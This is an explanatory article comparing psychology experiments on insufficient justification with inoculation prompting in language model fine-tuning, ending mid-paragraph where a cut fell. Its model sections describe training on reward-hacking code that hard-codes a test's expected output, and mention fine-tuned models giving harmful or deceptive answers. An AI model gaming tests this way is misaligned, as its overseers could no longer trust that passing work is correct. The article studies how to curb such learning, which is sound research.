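# Insufficient justification in people and inoculation prompting in language models

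## The two findings and the question they raise

In social psychology, insufficient justification is an outside reason that is strong enough to make a person do something but too weak, in that person's own view, to explain why they did it. The standard example is being paid a dollar to tell a small lie. Psychologists have reported since 1959 that people who lie for so little shift their beliefs towards the lie more than people who lie for a strong outside reason, such as high pay. In 2025, machine-learning researchers reported a pattern that looks similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When they trained models on examples of bad behaviour, the models showed less of it afterwards if the training prompts had openly asked for it. The researchers called the method inoculation prompting.

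Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave students at Stanford University an hour of deliberately monotonous work. The experimenter then told some of them, falsely, that his usual assistant could not come, and offered to hire them to fill in by telling the next participant that the work had been fun. He paid them either one dollar or twenty dollars. The next participant was really an undergraduate whom the experimenters had hired. Afterwards an interviewer asked each student how enjoyable the work had been.

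In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on solutions to programming exercises. Each exercise came with one test case, consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should return for it. The solutions cheated by having the expected output written into the code and returning it. One exercise, which appears in the discussion under the researchers' announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, asks for a function that picks the first item out of every list it receives. The test case supplies two lists, one holding 1 and 2 and the other holding 3, and expects 1 and 3 back. A cheating function would return 1 and 3 whatever lists it received.

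Wichers and colleagues trained some copies of the model on the unchanged exercises and others on the same exercises with an added instruction to write code that would pass the one test the model had been shown and "fail on all other inputs". They then gave all the copies new exercises without the instruction and counted how often the solutions were cheats.

### The design they share

In both experiments, a person or a model does something with or without a good outside reason, and is tested later, when the reason no longer applies. Psychologists call such a reason an external justification. It can be a payment, a threat, an order, or anything else in the situation that accounts for the act. The parts of the two experiments correspond roughly as follows.

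| | Festinger and Carlsmith | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Telling a stranger that dull work was fun | Code that passes one test by cheating |
| Strong outside reason | Twenty dollars | A sentence in the prompt that asks for such code |
| Weak reason or none | One dollar | The same prompt without the sentence |
| Baseline without the act | Students whom nobody asked to lie | The model before this training |
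| Later test | A rating of the work | New exercises without the sentence |

No published study appears to test this parallel directly. It is an inference from the two procedures, and it is inexact in several ways.

The human experiment compares a strong justification with a weak one. Students in the weak condition were still offered a dollar, and the experimenter had also told them that the study needed their help. The model experiment compares a justification with none, because its plain prompt contains no reason to cheat.

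The outside reason also disappears in different ways. When the students gave their ratings, they still had the money and knew what they had earned it for, but it was no longer connected to their answers. The psychology department had announced beforehand that it was interviewing students to improve its experiments, so the interview seemed separate, and the interviewer did not know what each student had received. For the model, the added sentence is simply missing from the test prompt, and the model carries forward only what training changed inside it.

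The act itself must also be the same in every group for the comparison to mean much. People can refuse, and Festinger and Carlsmith criticised a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman because more people complied as the reward grew, so his groups differed in who had complied as well as in what they had received. Even when everyone agrees to lie, some may lie with more conviction, so Festinger and Carlsmith recorded the conversations and had raters score them. The model experiment avoids both problems because the two training runs use exactly the same cheating solutions.

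The solutions are identical because the model did not write them, and this is the largest difference between the designs. A student in the 1959 experiment chose his words and said them to another person face to face. The training data in the model experiment held finished solutions, and training made the model more likely to produce similar ones. That is closer to copying out another pupil's cheating than to cheating on one's own. "The act" therefore means less for the model than for the student, though the parallel can still hold because the question in both cases is what remains afterwards.

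### What happens when a model is fine-tuned

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, which both of the 2025 papers used, each example pairs a prompt x with a response y. Training adjusts the parameters to lower −log p(y | x), which decreases as the model gives the response a higher probability. After enough examples, the model tends to respond to similar prompts in a similar way.

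Inoculation prompting keeps y unchanged and replaces x with x′, the same prompt plus an instruction that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour. Training then lowers −log p(y | x′). At test time the researchers return to x, which in this setting is a neutral prompt that neither requests nor forbids the behaviour.

The instruction can go in the user's message, where Wichers and colleagues put it, or in the system prompt. A system prompt comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave throughout it. The operator of a chatbot usually writes it, and the user often never sees it. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) shows the layouts that several open models use. In its templates for Qwen and Llama 3, the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" comes first, followed by the user's message and the model's answer.

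A second group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), worked on the same idea at the same time and published under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. The two groups found out about each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a common name and release date. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues began with an example that involves no misconduct, which makes the mechanics easy to see. They took short arithmetic problems and had another model rewrite the correct solutions in Spanish and in capital letters. Here is one training pair before and after they add the instruction.

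| Part of the example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | "You always speak in Spanish." |
| Question | Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many in all? | The same |
| Response that the model learns from | A worked solution in Spanish capitals, ending "72 CLIPS EN TOTAL EN ABRIL Y MAYO" | The same |

Nothing else in the data changes. The response is in Spanish and in capital letters on both sides of the table. Only the prompt on the right accounts for the Spanish, and no prompt on either side accounts for the capital letters.

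Answering in Spanish and writing in capitals are two traits in this data. Tan and colleagues use "trait" to mean a tendency in the model's behaviour, such as flattering the user or writing insecure code. To measure a trait, they prompt the trained model and have a second model judge the responses. For Spanish, the judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how much of it is in Spanish, and the researchers count the trait as present if the score is above 50.

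Tan and colleagues took the prompts for this test from a general collection of chat requests because most of them look nothing like an arithmetic problem about clips. Generalization is the appearance of trained behaviour in situations unlike those in training. For example, a model that has seen only Spanish arithmetic has generalized the trait if it responds in Spanish to a request for travel advice. Developers often want this from fine-tuning, but it becomes a problem when the examples also teach something unwanted. A developer who wants a model to write in capital letters, but whose only examples are also in Spanish, would want the model to generalize the capitals without the Spanish.

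The same problem arises with cheating. A developer may want a model that writes better code but be unable to reliably tell good code from code that just happens to pass a test. Wichers and colleagues point out that checking the examples more carefully, the usual remedy, can be expensive or impossible. They instead keep the flawed examples and change the request so that it asks for the flawed behavior.

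Inoculation prompting could be confused with a different idea from older work in psychology. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) compared showing people refuted arguments against a belief, so that they would resist stronger arguments later, to inoculating them with a weakened virus.

### Three things a lie might change

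To study how telling a lie affects the liar's opinion, psychologists need an attitude measure, a procedure for turning an opinion into a number. The 1959 experiment used a single question. The interviewer asked whether the work had been interesting and enjoyable, let the student talk about it, and then asked for a rating from −5 (extremely dull and boring) to +5 (extremely interesting and enjoyable). Nobody had asked the students for a rating before the lie, so Festinger and Carlsmith inferred change by comparing the students who had lied with those who had not been asked to lie. The measure works only if people answer frankly, which is another reason the experimenters took such trouble to make the interview appear to be run by someone else.

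But the student's opinion of the dull work with spools and pegs is only one of the things that a lie might change. He may come to believe what he said, that the work was rather fun. He may come to see himself as a person who deceives strangers when someone asks him to. Or he may lie more readily the next time. These changes in belief, self-image and conduct need not occur together. A change in belief could even prevent a change in self-image, because a student who comes to believe that the work was fun has, as far as he can now tell, said nothing false, and he can go on thinking of himself as honest.

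Festinger and Carlsmith measured belief. In the interview, they also asked the students what they had learned about their own ability, how scientifically valuable the experiment was, and whether they would take part in a similar one. They did not ask the students how honest they considered themselves or give them a second chance to lie.

Later accounts of the experiment often focus on self-image. The textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, for instance, describes a conflict between the student's view of himself as smart and decent and his having lied for very little money. In the 1959 paper, the conflict is simply that the student believes one thing and has said the opposite. Self-image may well be part of the explanation, but the experiment did not measure it.

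Ratings of this kind, of a task or an opinion, became the usual outcome measure in experiments on induced compliance, in which researchers lead people to say or write something they do not believe and then measure their attitude. In some related experiments, researchers observed behaviour instead. The textbook chapter describes one from 1973, in which Mark Lepper and colleagues promised some children an award for drawing with felt-tip markers and later observed how much the children played with the markers when no award was on offer. That behaviour has nothing to do with honesty. Researchers have studied people's later honesty and self-image in separate experiments.

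Researchers who study models almost exclusively measure behavior. Wichers and colleagues report how often a model writes code that cheats and, in another experiment, how often it agrees with a user who gets a sum wrong. Tan and colleagues report how often a response is in Spanish or is harmful. These behaviors usually don't involve a belief that researchers could ask the model about. For example, a correct sum in Spanish contains no false claim, and strictly speaking, neither does a function that always returns 1 and 3.

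A few studies come closer to measuring self-image. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) counts how often certain fine-tuned models identify themselves as Hitler, and separately how often they give misaligned (harmful or deceptive) answers. The separate counts are useful because what a model calls itself may not match what it does. Even so, the name a model gives when asked is still part of its output, and it would take further argument to treat it as the model's view of itself.

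The best-known human result concerns belief, whereas the main results on models concern conduct. The 1959 experiment therefore cannot show that people paid well to lie stay more honest than people paid badly, which would be the closest human parallel to a model that cheats less after training on cheating it was told to do.

### Two questions

Do the outcomes match? And if they do, do they match for the same reason?

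The outcomes match if, in both people and models, a strong outside reason for a behaviour produces less lasting change than a weak one, and if the change is of the same kind. Experiments can settle that. It is harder to establish whether the outcomes have the same explanation, because different processes can produce the same pattern. Psychologists have attributed the human result to the discomfort of contradicting oneself, and also to the way people infer their own attitudes from what they did and why. In Tan and colleagues' explanation of their result, the instruction makes the response less surprising to the model, so training has less to change. This does not require the model to feel discomfort or draw conclusions about itself. Yet the wording used for models is sometimes close to that of psychology. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that a model generalizes less from behaviour that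 is "induced externally", a phrase that would also fit a textbook account of external justification.

Festinger and Carlsmith predicted that opinion change would shrink as the payment rose above the minimum needed to get people to lie. Wichers and colleagues predicted that an instruction would work better the more bad behaviour it produced in the model before fine-tuning. Both predictions concern stronger justifications, but they measure strength differently. In the human experiment, both payments are enough to get the lie, and they differ in how far they exceed the minimum. In the model experiment, strength is the amount of bad behaviour the instruction produces. By that measure, one dollar and twenty dollars would be about equally strong.

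## 1957–1972: why a well-paid lie changes belief less

In a 1953 experiment that Leon Festinger and Carlsmith later criticised, Herbert Kelman found that people who received a larger reward changed their opinions less than those who received a smaller one. He had naturally expected the opposite. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, predicts that a large payment will change a liar's opinion less than a small one.

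According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort, called dissonance, when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Festinger (1962), in his *Scientific American* article *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared it to hunger. Just as hunger drives people to eat, dissonance drives them to reduce the conflict by changing an opinion, an action or their view of the facts. Two pieces of knowledge are dissonant when the person would not expect them to go together. For example, a person might stand unprotected in the rain and stay dry, or a student might think an hour's work was dull and know that he has just called it fun.

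The student could remove the conflict by taking back the lie. Festinger therefore limited his argument to statements that a person can no longer withdraw, so that the main thing that can still change is the person's private opinion.

### Dissonance as a ratio

Festinger and Carlsmith put the theory into a small formula. Take one thing that the student knows, namely that he told the next participant the work was fun. Let D be the combined weight of everything in his mind that conflicts with having said so, chiefly his opinion that the work was dull. Let C be the combined weight of everything that supports having said so, such as the money and the experimenter's need for help. The amount of dissonance then depends on

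D / (D + C)

which is 0 when nothing conflicts with the lie and 1 when nothing supports it.

Suppose that D is 6 for every student, and that C is 2 for a student who gets one dollar and 14 for a student who gets twenty. The ratio is then 6/8, or 0.75, for the one-dollar student and 6/20, or 0.30, for the twenty-dollar student. Festinger and Carlsmith never assigned any numbers, but these invented ones help show how the one-dollar student can reduce his discomfort.

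| Student | D | C | D / (D + C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received twenty dollars | 6 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Received one dollar | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Received one dollar, now finds the work less dull | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Received one dollar, now thinks the study more important | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |

The one-dollar student can lower D by coming to like the work, or raise C by finding better reasons for what he did. If he changed only his opinion of the work, he would have to bring D below 1 to be as comfortable as the twenty-dollar student.

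The formula also explains why the smallest effective payment should change opinions most. If the experimenter offers too little, the student refuses and has no lie to justify. Every dollar beyond the smallest amount he will accept adds to C and lowers the ratio. More money never brings the ratio to zero, so even a well-paid liar should change his mind slightly. But because nobody can measure D or C directly, an experiment can test only whether more pay means less change, not whether this formula is more accurate than, say, subtracting C from D.

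### The 1959 experiment in detail

Seventy-one male students signed up for a two-hour study called "Measures of Performance". Each spent the first half hour using one hand to fill a tray with twelve spools, empty it and fill it again. He spent the second half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat beside him with a stopwatch and took notes, so that these tasks would seem to be the whole study.

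The experimenter then gave the student a false explanation of the study. He said that there were two groups and that the student had been in the one that received no introduction. In the other group, he said, a hired student pretended to have just finished the experiment and told people how enjoyable it was before they started. He showed the student a sheet with the points the hired student was supposed to make: the experiment was fun, interesting, intriguing and exciting.

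Students in the control group heard this explanation too. They then waited four minutes in the secretary's office and went to the interview. When the experimenter made his offer to the other students, he became hesitant and embarrassed, as if he had never had to ask such a favour before. The payment also covered being on call in case the regular assistant was absent again. If a student hesitated, the experimenter assured him it would only take a few minutes. The student took the money and signed a receipt.

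The young woman who played the next participant said little until the student had praised the tasks. Then she said that a friend had found the experiment boring and advised her to get out of it. Most students replied with something like "Oh, no, it's really very interesting." After two minutes the experimenter came back. On the way to the interview he told every student, including the controls, that most people found the tasks quite interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith added this to make it easier for any student who wanted to persuade himself that the tasks were interesting.

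The analysis excluded eleven of the 71 students. Five suspected the real purpose of the payment, and three refused the job. Two took the dollar and then told the woman that they had been hired to call a boring experiment fun. One lied to her for a dollar and immediately demanded her phone number so that he could explain. The exclusions removed seven of the 27 students in the one-dollar group and four of the 24 in the twenty-dollar group, leaving twenty in each of the three groups.

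The imbalance matters because several of the excluded one-dollar students had resisted the lie most, so dropping them could have raised the group's average. But the exclusions are unlikely to have produced the whole result. If all seven excluded students had rated the work as the average control student did, the one-dollar mean would have been about 0.9 instead of 1.35.

These are the average answers to the four interview questions.

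| Question | Control | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the work enjoyable? (−5 to +5) | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Did you learn about your own ability? (0 to 10) | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| Was the study scientifically important? (0 to 10) | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| Would you take part in a similar study? (−5 to +5) | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

Only the first question gave a statistically clear result. The one-dollar students rated the work higher than the controls did (p = 0.02) and higher than the twenty-dollar students did (p = 0.03). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The twenty-dollar students had told the same lie, but their ratings did not differ reliably from those of the controls, who had told no lie.

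The answers about taking part again follow the same order, with gaps just as large, but they varied more from student to student. The p-values for the one-dollar group were 0.08 against the controls and 0.15 against the twenty-dollar group. Festinger and Carlsmith asked about scientific importance because a student might ease his discomfort by deciding that he had lied for a valuable study, as in the last row of the table of ratios. The one-dollar students gave the highest ratings, but the evidence was again weak (p = 0.08 against the twenty-dollar group). The question about learning was a check. The lie gave students no reason to change that answer, and the three groups barely differed.

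The famous result is a difference of 1.4 points on an 11-point scale between two groups of twenty. The test statistic in the paper implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.7 points, so the true effect could have been large or almost nothing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a far larger test of induced compliance that has since challenged the general pattern.

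Festinger and Carlsmith ruled out one competing explanation. In experiments from 1954 and 1956, Irving Janis and Bert King had found that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who read out or listened to a prepared one. Janis and King thought the improvisers had persuaded themselves by thinking up new arguments. If the one-dollar students had worked harder at the lie, that could explain their ratings of the task. But the recordings showed no sign that they had, as two raters who did not know what each student had been paid gave the twenty-dollar students slightly higher scores on all five measures, including 5.50 against 4.79 out of 10 for how convincing they were.

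Festinger reported that Arthur Cohen of New York University found a similar pattern. Cohen paid people ten dollars, five dollars, one dollar or fifty cents to write an essay against their own opinion, then had them fill in an unsigned questionnaire on the issue. The less he paid them, the more they moved towards what they had written. Because Cohen used a different task and four levels of pay instead of two, the result is harder to attribute to something peculiar about twenty dollars or about spools and pegs.

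### Bem's observer

The social psychologist Daryl Bem accepted these results but rejected discomfort as the explanation. In papers from 1965 and 1967, and in a revised statement of 1972, he proposed self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would.

Bem took the idea from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, a master's thesis (Sivacek, 1978), sets out the argument. Parents can teach a child the word "yellow" by pointing at yellow things, but they can't point at the child's feelings. They guess at those from what the child does, and the child learns to guess in the same way. There are exceptions, such as a child who is crying over an injury and learns that "it hurts". But Bem thought that people have much less direct access to their own minds than they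 suppose. One of his examples is a man who always eats brown bread. The man and his wife both conclude from the same evidence that he likes it.

Bem argued that a student in the 1959 experiment judged his own praise of the work as he would judge a speaker's praise of a product. A speaker paid one dollar has little reason to say anything he doesn't mean, so a student paid that much takes his own praise at face value and concludes that he rather liked the work. Twenty dollars would explain the praise whether he meant it or not, so a student paid that much can't infer his opinion from what he said. In this account, the student has no conflict to resolve, because he has no settled opinion until the interviewer asks for one.

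To support this, Bem described the experiment to people who had not been in it and asked them to estimate the attitude of a student who had told the lie for one of the two payments. They thought the one-dollar student liked the work more. These observers had not told the lie themselves, so they could not have felt dissonance about it. Bem concluded that the original students had probably reached their ratings by the same kind of reasoning.

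This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Observers could predict the students' ratings by reasoning even if discomfort produced those ratings, just as someone who has never been hungry could predict that a man who has missed two meals will eat. The simulation shows that discomfort isn't necessary to arrive at the ratings, but it doesn't rule out that the students felt it.

Critics also doubted that the observers had reasoned as Bem said. Bem's descriptions did not give the particular student's opinion before the lie, so Russell Jones and colleagues suggested in 1968 that observers might have supposed that anyone willing to praise the work for a dollar must have liked it from the start. When the researchers repeated several of Bem's simulations, observers thought that fewer people would agree for the smaller sum. When the researchers stated the particular person's initial attitude,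 the pattern reversed, and observers expected a more favourable attitude from the better-paid person.

Bem replied that asking what sort of man would do this for a dollar was exactly the kind of inference he had in mind. He also argued that telling observers the initial attitude gave them information that the original participants no longer had. In his view, information from new behaviour replaces what people knew about their attitude, so they neither remember the old attitude nor notice a change. He and Keith McConnell published evidence for this in 1970. But a 1974 critic pointed out that the evidence is also consistent with dissonance theory, because people might change their minds to reduce discomfort and then forget their earlier opinion or keep quiet about it.

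Sivacek suspected instead that observers treated the size of the payment as information about the job. An experimenter who offers twenty dollars for a two-minute conversation presumably expects people to find it objectionable. In Sivacek's experiments, observers reproduced the usual pattern, but it became much weaker when they learned that chance had determined the payment. This counts against Bem's explanation, because twenty dollars is the same incentive to lie however the amount was chosen. Observers who were judging only the speaker's sincerity should have given the same answers in both cases.

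The wording of a simulation can also affect its results. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) concluded that the results depend on where observers focus. Observers who focused on the person explained the act by what the person wanted, while those who focused on the situation explained it by outside pressures. A description of the experiment that emphasizes either one may therefore produce the answer it is supposed to test.

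In a revision of his theory that is relevant to the 1959 result, Bem conceded that people judge themselves as an observer would only to the extent that their "internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Sivacek objected that this makes the theory hard to refute, because Bem never specified how weak the cues must be. For example, Bem and two colleagues found that people rated electric shocks they escaped as more painful than shocks they endured, as if they had inferred the pain from their own escape. Other researchers later found this only among people with a high tolerance for shocks, while people with a low tolerance showed the reverse. Bem explained that fear had overridden the inference in the low-tolerance group, but this kind of explanation could account for almost any failure of a theory.

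Even so, Bem's theory may apply to the spools and pegs. The control students' average rating was only −0.45 on a scale that went down to −5, so as a group they were close to neutral about the work. If most students had no strong feeling about it, they could have inferred their opinion from their own behavior. The average could hide a mixture of students who hated the work and students who liked it, but the ratings don't rule out Bem's reading. To decide between the theories, experimenters needed evidence about the discomfort itself, which they began to collect in the following years.

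### The truth light and the lie light

Bem's theory applies to more than money. It predicts that people will be more inclined to believe what they hear themselves say when something that usually accompanies truthful speech is present, and less inclined when the cue is one that usually accompanies lying. Bem tested this with coloured lights. In an experiment published in 1965, the statements were opinions about cartoons. In *Inducing belief in false confessions* (1966), they were claims about what the speaker had just done, which could be checked against the facts.

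Christina Maslach at Stanford thought Bem's study important enough to repeat, partly because it might have implications for police interrogation, and Bem had tested only a small sample. She reported results from 55 students in *The "Truth" About False Confessions* (Maslach, 1970). Each student first received a list of common nouns and crossed out the fifty that also appeared on a second sheet, then answered fifty personal questions on a form, such as what they had eaten for dinner the night before.

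In the training that followed, the student sat in a soundproof room while the experimenter read out the personal questions over an intercom. After each question, a red or white light came on. Half the students had to answer truthfully when the light was red and falsely when it was white, and the other half did the reverse. The students believed that the study was about lie detection and that the lights belonged to equipment for recording their voices.

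Finally, each student had to state that they had or had not crossed out particular words, forty statements in all. Half of these "confessions" were false. One of the lights was on during each statement, and each student made ten false and ten true statements under each light. After each statement, the student said whether they really had crossed out the word and rated how sure they were from 1 to 5.

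Bem's theory predicts that people believe what they say under the truth light and distrust it under the lie light. False statements should therefore cause more memory errors under the truth light, and true statements should cause more under the lie light. Bem had reported both effects. Maslach found the following numbers of memory errors out of ten.

| | Truth light | Lie light |
|---|---|---|
| After a false statement | 3.76 | 2.91 |
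| After a true statement | 3.04 | 2.49 |

The top row agrees with Bem's finding of 3.82 errors under the truth light and 1.82 under the lie light. In the bottom row, students also remembered better under the lie light when what they had said was true, and this difference was statistically significant too. This contradicts Bem, because if the lie light had worked by making students distrust their own words, it should have made their memory worse in this case.

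Maslach concluded that the lie light made people more careful. During training, telling the truth had been easy, but to lie, students had to think of the truth and then of something different. The lie light may therefore have become a signal to slow down and concentrate. Some students volunteered that they had felt tense and attentive under it and had relaxed under the "friendly" light. Maslach arrived at this explanation after an early look at the data, then began recording how long students took to answer, their heart rate and the electrical response of their skin. All three measures differed in the direction she expected, but none of the differences was significant, so her evidence for this explanation is weaker than her evidence against Bem.

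The results for individual students support Bem even less. About half (51 per cent) made fewer errors under the lie light whichever kind of statement they had made. Twenty per cent showed the crossover that Bem predicted, and 18 per cent showed the opposite crossover. If the lights had controlled students' belief in their own words, the predicted crossover should have been much more common than the opposite one.

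Maslach also questioned whether either experiment had shown that people came to believe false statements. If they had, they should have been as sure of those statements as of true ones, but confidence fell as errors rose. The students seem to have become confused about what they had done rather than persuaded, though such confusion may make someone easier to persuade later.

These are the human experiments most similar to inoculation prompting, although the comparison is an inference from the procedures. While a payment gives someone a reason to lie, the lie light signalled that the experimenter had asked for a falsehood, much as a system prompt can indicate that the next answer is supposed to be bad code. The students also had no say in the content of their statements, just as a model in supervised fine-tuning does not write the responses it learns from. But they answered the memory question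 directly after each statement, and nobody tested them later with the lights off, which is the condition that matters most for a model.

Maslach's design included true statements as well as false ones. With false statements alone, the lie light would have seemed to protect people from being influenced by their own lies, but the results for true statements showed that it affected memory in general. An inoculation prompt, similarly, might suppress only the requested trait or might weaken everything the model learns from those examples. In Tan and colleagues' Spanish arithmetic experiment, the capital letters provide the same check as Maslach's true statements. If the model also stopped writing in capitals, the prompt's effect would be more general than accounting for the Spanish.

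### Discounting

Bem's observer gives less weight to a student's sincerity when twenty dollars would explain his words just as well. The psychologist Harold Kelley stated the general rule, known as the discounting principle, that people give less weight to one possible cause of an act when another sufficient cause is present. In *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change Following Counterattitudinal Behavior*, Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980) count Kelley and Bem among the many theorists who treat payment as a circumstance that affects how responsible people are for what they do. On that view, paying someone well has much the same effect as leaving them little choice.

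In probability theory the same pattern goes by the name of explaining away, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it should be. Suppose that an observer hears someone tell a lie for money and wants to know whether the speaker is a dishonest person. Before the lie, the observer thinks that 10 per cent of people are dishonest. The rule is

P(dishonest | lie) = P(lie | dishonest) × P(dishonest) / P(lie)

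where P(lie) is the share of all people, honest or not, who would tell the lie. Assume that 90 per cent of dishonest people and 30 per cent of honest people would do it for one dollar, and that the figures for twenty dollars are 95 and 85 per cent. The table applies this to a thousand people.

| | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest people who lie (out of 100) | 90 | 95 |
| Honest people who lie (out of 900) | 270 | 765 |
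| Everyone who lies | 360 | 860 |
| Share of the liars who are dishonest | 0.25 | 0.11 |

A lie for one dollar raises the probability that the speaker is dishonest from 0.10 to 0.25, while a lie for twenty dollars raises it only to 0.11. Most of the dishonest people would have lied for one dollar, but the larger payment leads nearly five hundred more honest people to lie, so a twenty-dollar lie is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

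The same calculation works for Festinger and Carlsmith's question if "liked the work" replaces "dishonest". Praise from a student paid one dollar is then good evidence that the student liked the work, but the same praise is poor evidence if the payment was twenty. If Bem is right that people judge themselves in this way, the calculation also works when the speaker and the observer are the same person.

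But the numbers in the table are based on the assumption that only 36 per cent of people would lie for a dollar, and in the real experiment almost everybody agreed to. In the one-dollar group, 26 of the 27 students agreed (96 per cent), as did 22 of the 24 in the twenty-dollar group (92 per cent).

These rates limit what anyone could correctly infer from the lie. Even if every dishonest person lies, the probability that someone who lied is dishonest cannot exceed the starting probability divided by the share of people who lie. With a starting probability of 0.10, that limit is 0.104 for one dollar and 0.109 for twenty. Counting the two students who took the dollar and then told the woman the truth as refusals raises the first figure only to about 0.11. An observer who knew these rates would have learned almost nothing from the lie, whichever amount was paid.

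Discounting can therefore explain the students' ratings only if the students wrongly thought that a dollar was too little to make most people tell the lie. In fact, a dollar and a request from an embarrassed experimenter were enough for nearly everyone. The observers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues made a similar mistake when they guessed that fewer people would agree for the smaller sum. Festinger and Carlsmith did not ask their students what they thought others would do, so there is no direct evidence that the students made this mistake.

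Dissonance theory requires a similar assumption, although its formula makes this less obvious. C includes every reason for the lie, and the experimenter's request for help was a strong one. If the students had given the request its full weight, C might have been 20 with one dollar and 32 with twenty, the same difference of 12 as before. With D still at 6, the ratios would be 0.23 and 0.16, and the payment would hardly have mattered. For the ratio to fall from 0.75 to 0.30, the students must have given the request little weight, even though it did far more than the dollar to get them to lie.

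## 1964–1984: choice, consequences and the cases where payment works the other way

Dissonance theory and self-perception theory give different reasons why a well-paid lie changes belief less than a badly paid one. Incentive theory, which Irving Janis, Alan Elms and Milton Rosenberg defended in the mid-1960s, predicts that the well-paid lie changes belief more. On this theory, as Schlenker and colleagues describe it in their 1980 review of the dispute, a person who expects good money works harder on the case he has agreed to make, so he hears himself give better arguments for it. The money then rewards him for having taken that side.

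The first half builds on Janis and King's finding that improvised speeches changed the speakers' own opinions more than prepared ones. The 1959 recordings also support it slightly, because the better-paid students lied a little more convincingly. If they did persuade themselves that way, some other effect outweighed it.

### Rosenberg's objection

Rosenberg (1965), in *When dissonance fails*, suggested that the earlier results came from how experimenters had measured attitudes. Twenty dollars is an oddly large payment for a two-minute favour, so a student might suspect that the psychologists wanted to see whether they could buy him, and stick to his original opinion to show that they couldn't. Rosenberg called this worry about being judged "evaluation apprehension". If larger payments cause more of it, well-paid students will report less change even if dissonance has nothing to do with it.

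Festinger and Carlsmith had tried to prevent this by presenting the interview as somebody else's survey, though the experimenter who had paid the student also walked him to it. Rosenberg tried to remove the worry from the measurement altogether. His students wrote essays against their own opinion, and the more he paid them, the more their opinions moved towards what they had written, as incentive theory predicts. But this result is only indirect evidence for evaluation apprehension, and Rosenberg wrote that more direct investigation was "possible and desirable".

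Two other experiments from 1965 also failed to reproduce the 1959 pattern. Janis and Gilmore offered students one dollar or twenty to write a short essay. The twenty-dollar students were suspicious of the amount, yet they tended to change their attitudes more than the others (p < 0.10). If that trend is real, suspicion had the opposite effect from the one Rosenberg proposed. Elms and Janis paid students to argue that Americans should spend their four years of college in the Soviet Union. Only those who got the larger payment from an interviewer supposedly hired by the US State Department changed their minds. When the interviewer supposedly worked for the Soviet embassy, neither payment had any effect, so the size of the payment was not the only thing that mattered.

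### Freedom to refuse

In *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967) suggested that Rosenberg had unintentionally made it hard for his students to say no. In their first experiment, low pay produced more attitude change when people felt free to refuse, and high pay produced more when they had less freedom. In the second, they copied Rosenberg's procedure closely and got his result. When they altered the procedure so that people had a real option to refuse, low pay produced more change than high pay.

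People can count the money among their reasons for agreeing only if they learn the amount before they commit. If they learn it afterward, the payment can't have influenced their decision, so it can't justify that decision and can act only as a reward. Linder and colleagues concluded that low pay arouses dissonance only if people can still refuse once they know what they will get.

Both patterns are hard to dismiss as mistakes, because the same researchers produced both by changing the procedure. But choice does not explain every result. Janis and Gilmore's students were free to refuse, and the small difference that payment made was the opposite of what dissonance theory predicts.

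Experimenters could also hold payment constant and vary only choice. Croyle and Cooper (1983), in *Dissonance Arousal*, paid every student $2.50 to write about a proposed ban on alcohol at Princeton. All thirty students in their first experiment opposed the ban. The experimenter reminded some that taking part was voluntary and simply told others to start writing when he gave the signal. Here is how far each group moved towards the position in its essay, on a 31-point scale.

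| Essay | Choice | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| For the ban | Reminded that they could decline | 7.2 |
| For the ban | Told to begin | 2.5 |
| Against the ban | Reminded that they could decline | 2.4 |

Judging from the procedures, a model with an inoculation prompt is more like the students whom the experimenter told to begin than like the students who were paid twenty dollars. An instruction is closer to an order than to a payment, and the order seems to limit the change in both the students and the model. The comparison is weaker for the students who could decline, because a model that learns from finished responses cannot refuse them, whether or not the prompt contains an instruction.

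### A deceived listener and an anonymous essay

In 1966, J. Merrill Carlsmith, Barry Collins and Robert Helmreich compared two ways of going against one's own opinion. Some people lied face to face to someone secretly working for the experimenters, while others wrote an anonymous essay. Lower pay produced more opinion change after the lie, as in 1959, but higher pay produced more after the essay, as in Rosenberg's experiment.

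*Studies in Forced Compliance* (Helmreich and Collins, 1968) repeats the explanation from the 1966 paper. A student with a good reason to list arguments for a view he rejects may see no conflict in doing so. The ability to do this is, in the paper's words, the "hallmark of the open-minded and intellectual". But a student who tells a stranger that dull work was fun has misled somebody. Rosenberg instead proposed that essay writers have more opportunity to persuade themselves because they have to develop and rehearse arguments.

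To separate these explanations, Helmreich and Collins kept the task almost the same but varied how publicly each student had to endorse what he said. They chose students at the University of Texas who strongly opposed government control of family size. They paid 66 of them, all men, either 50 cents or $2.50 each to record arguments for such control, supposedly to see whether the recording would change the opinions of a psychology class.

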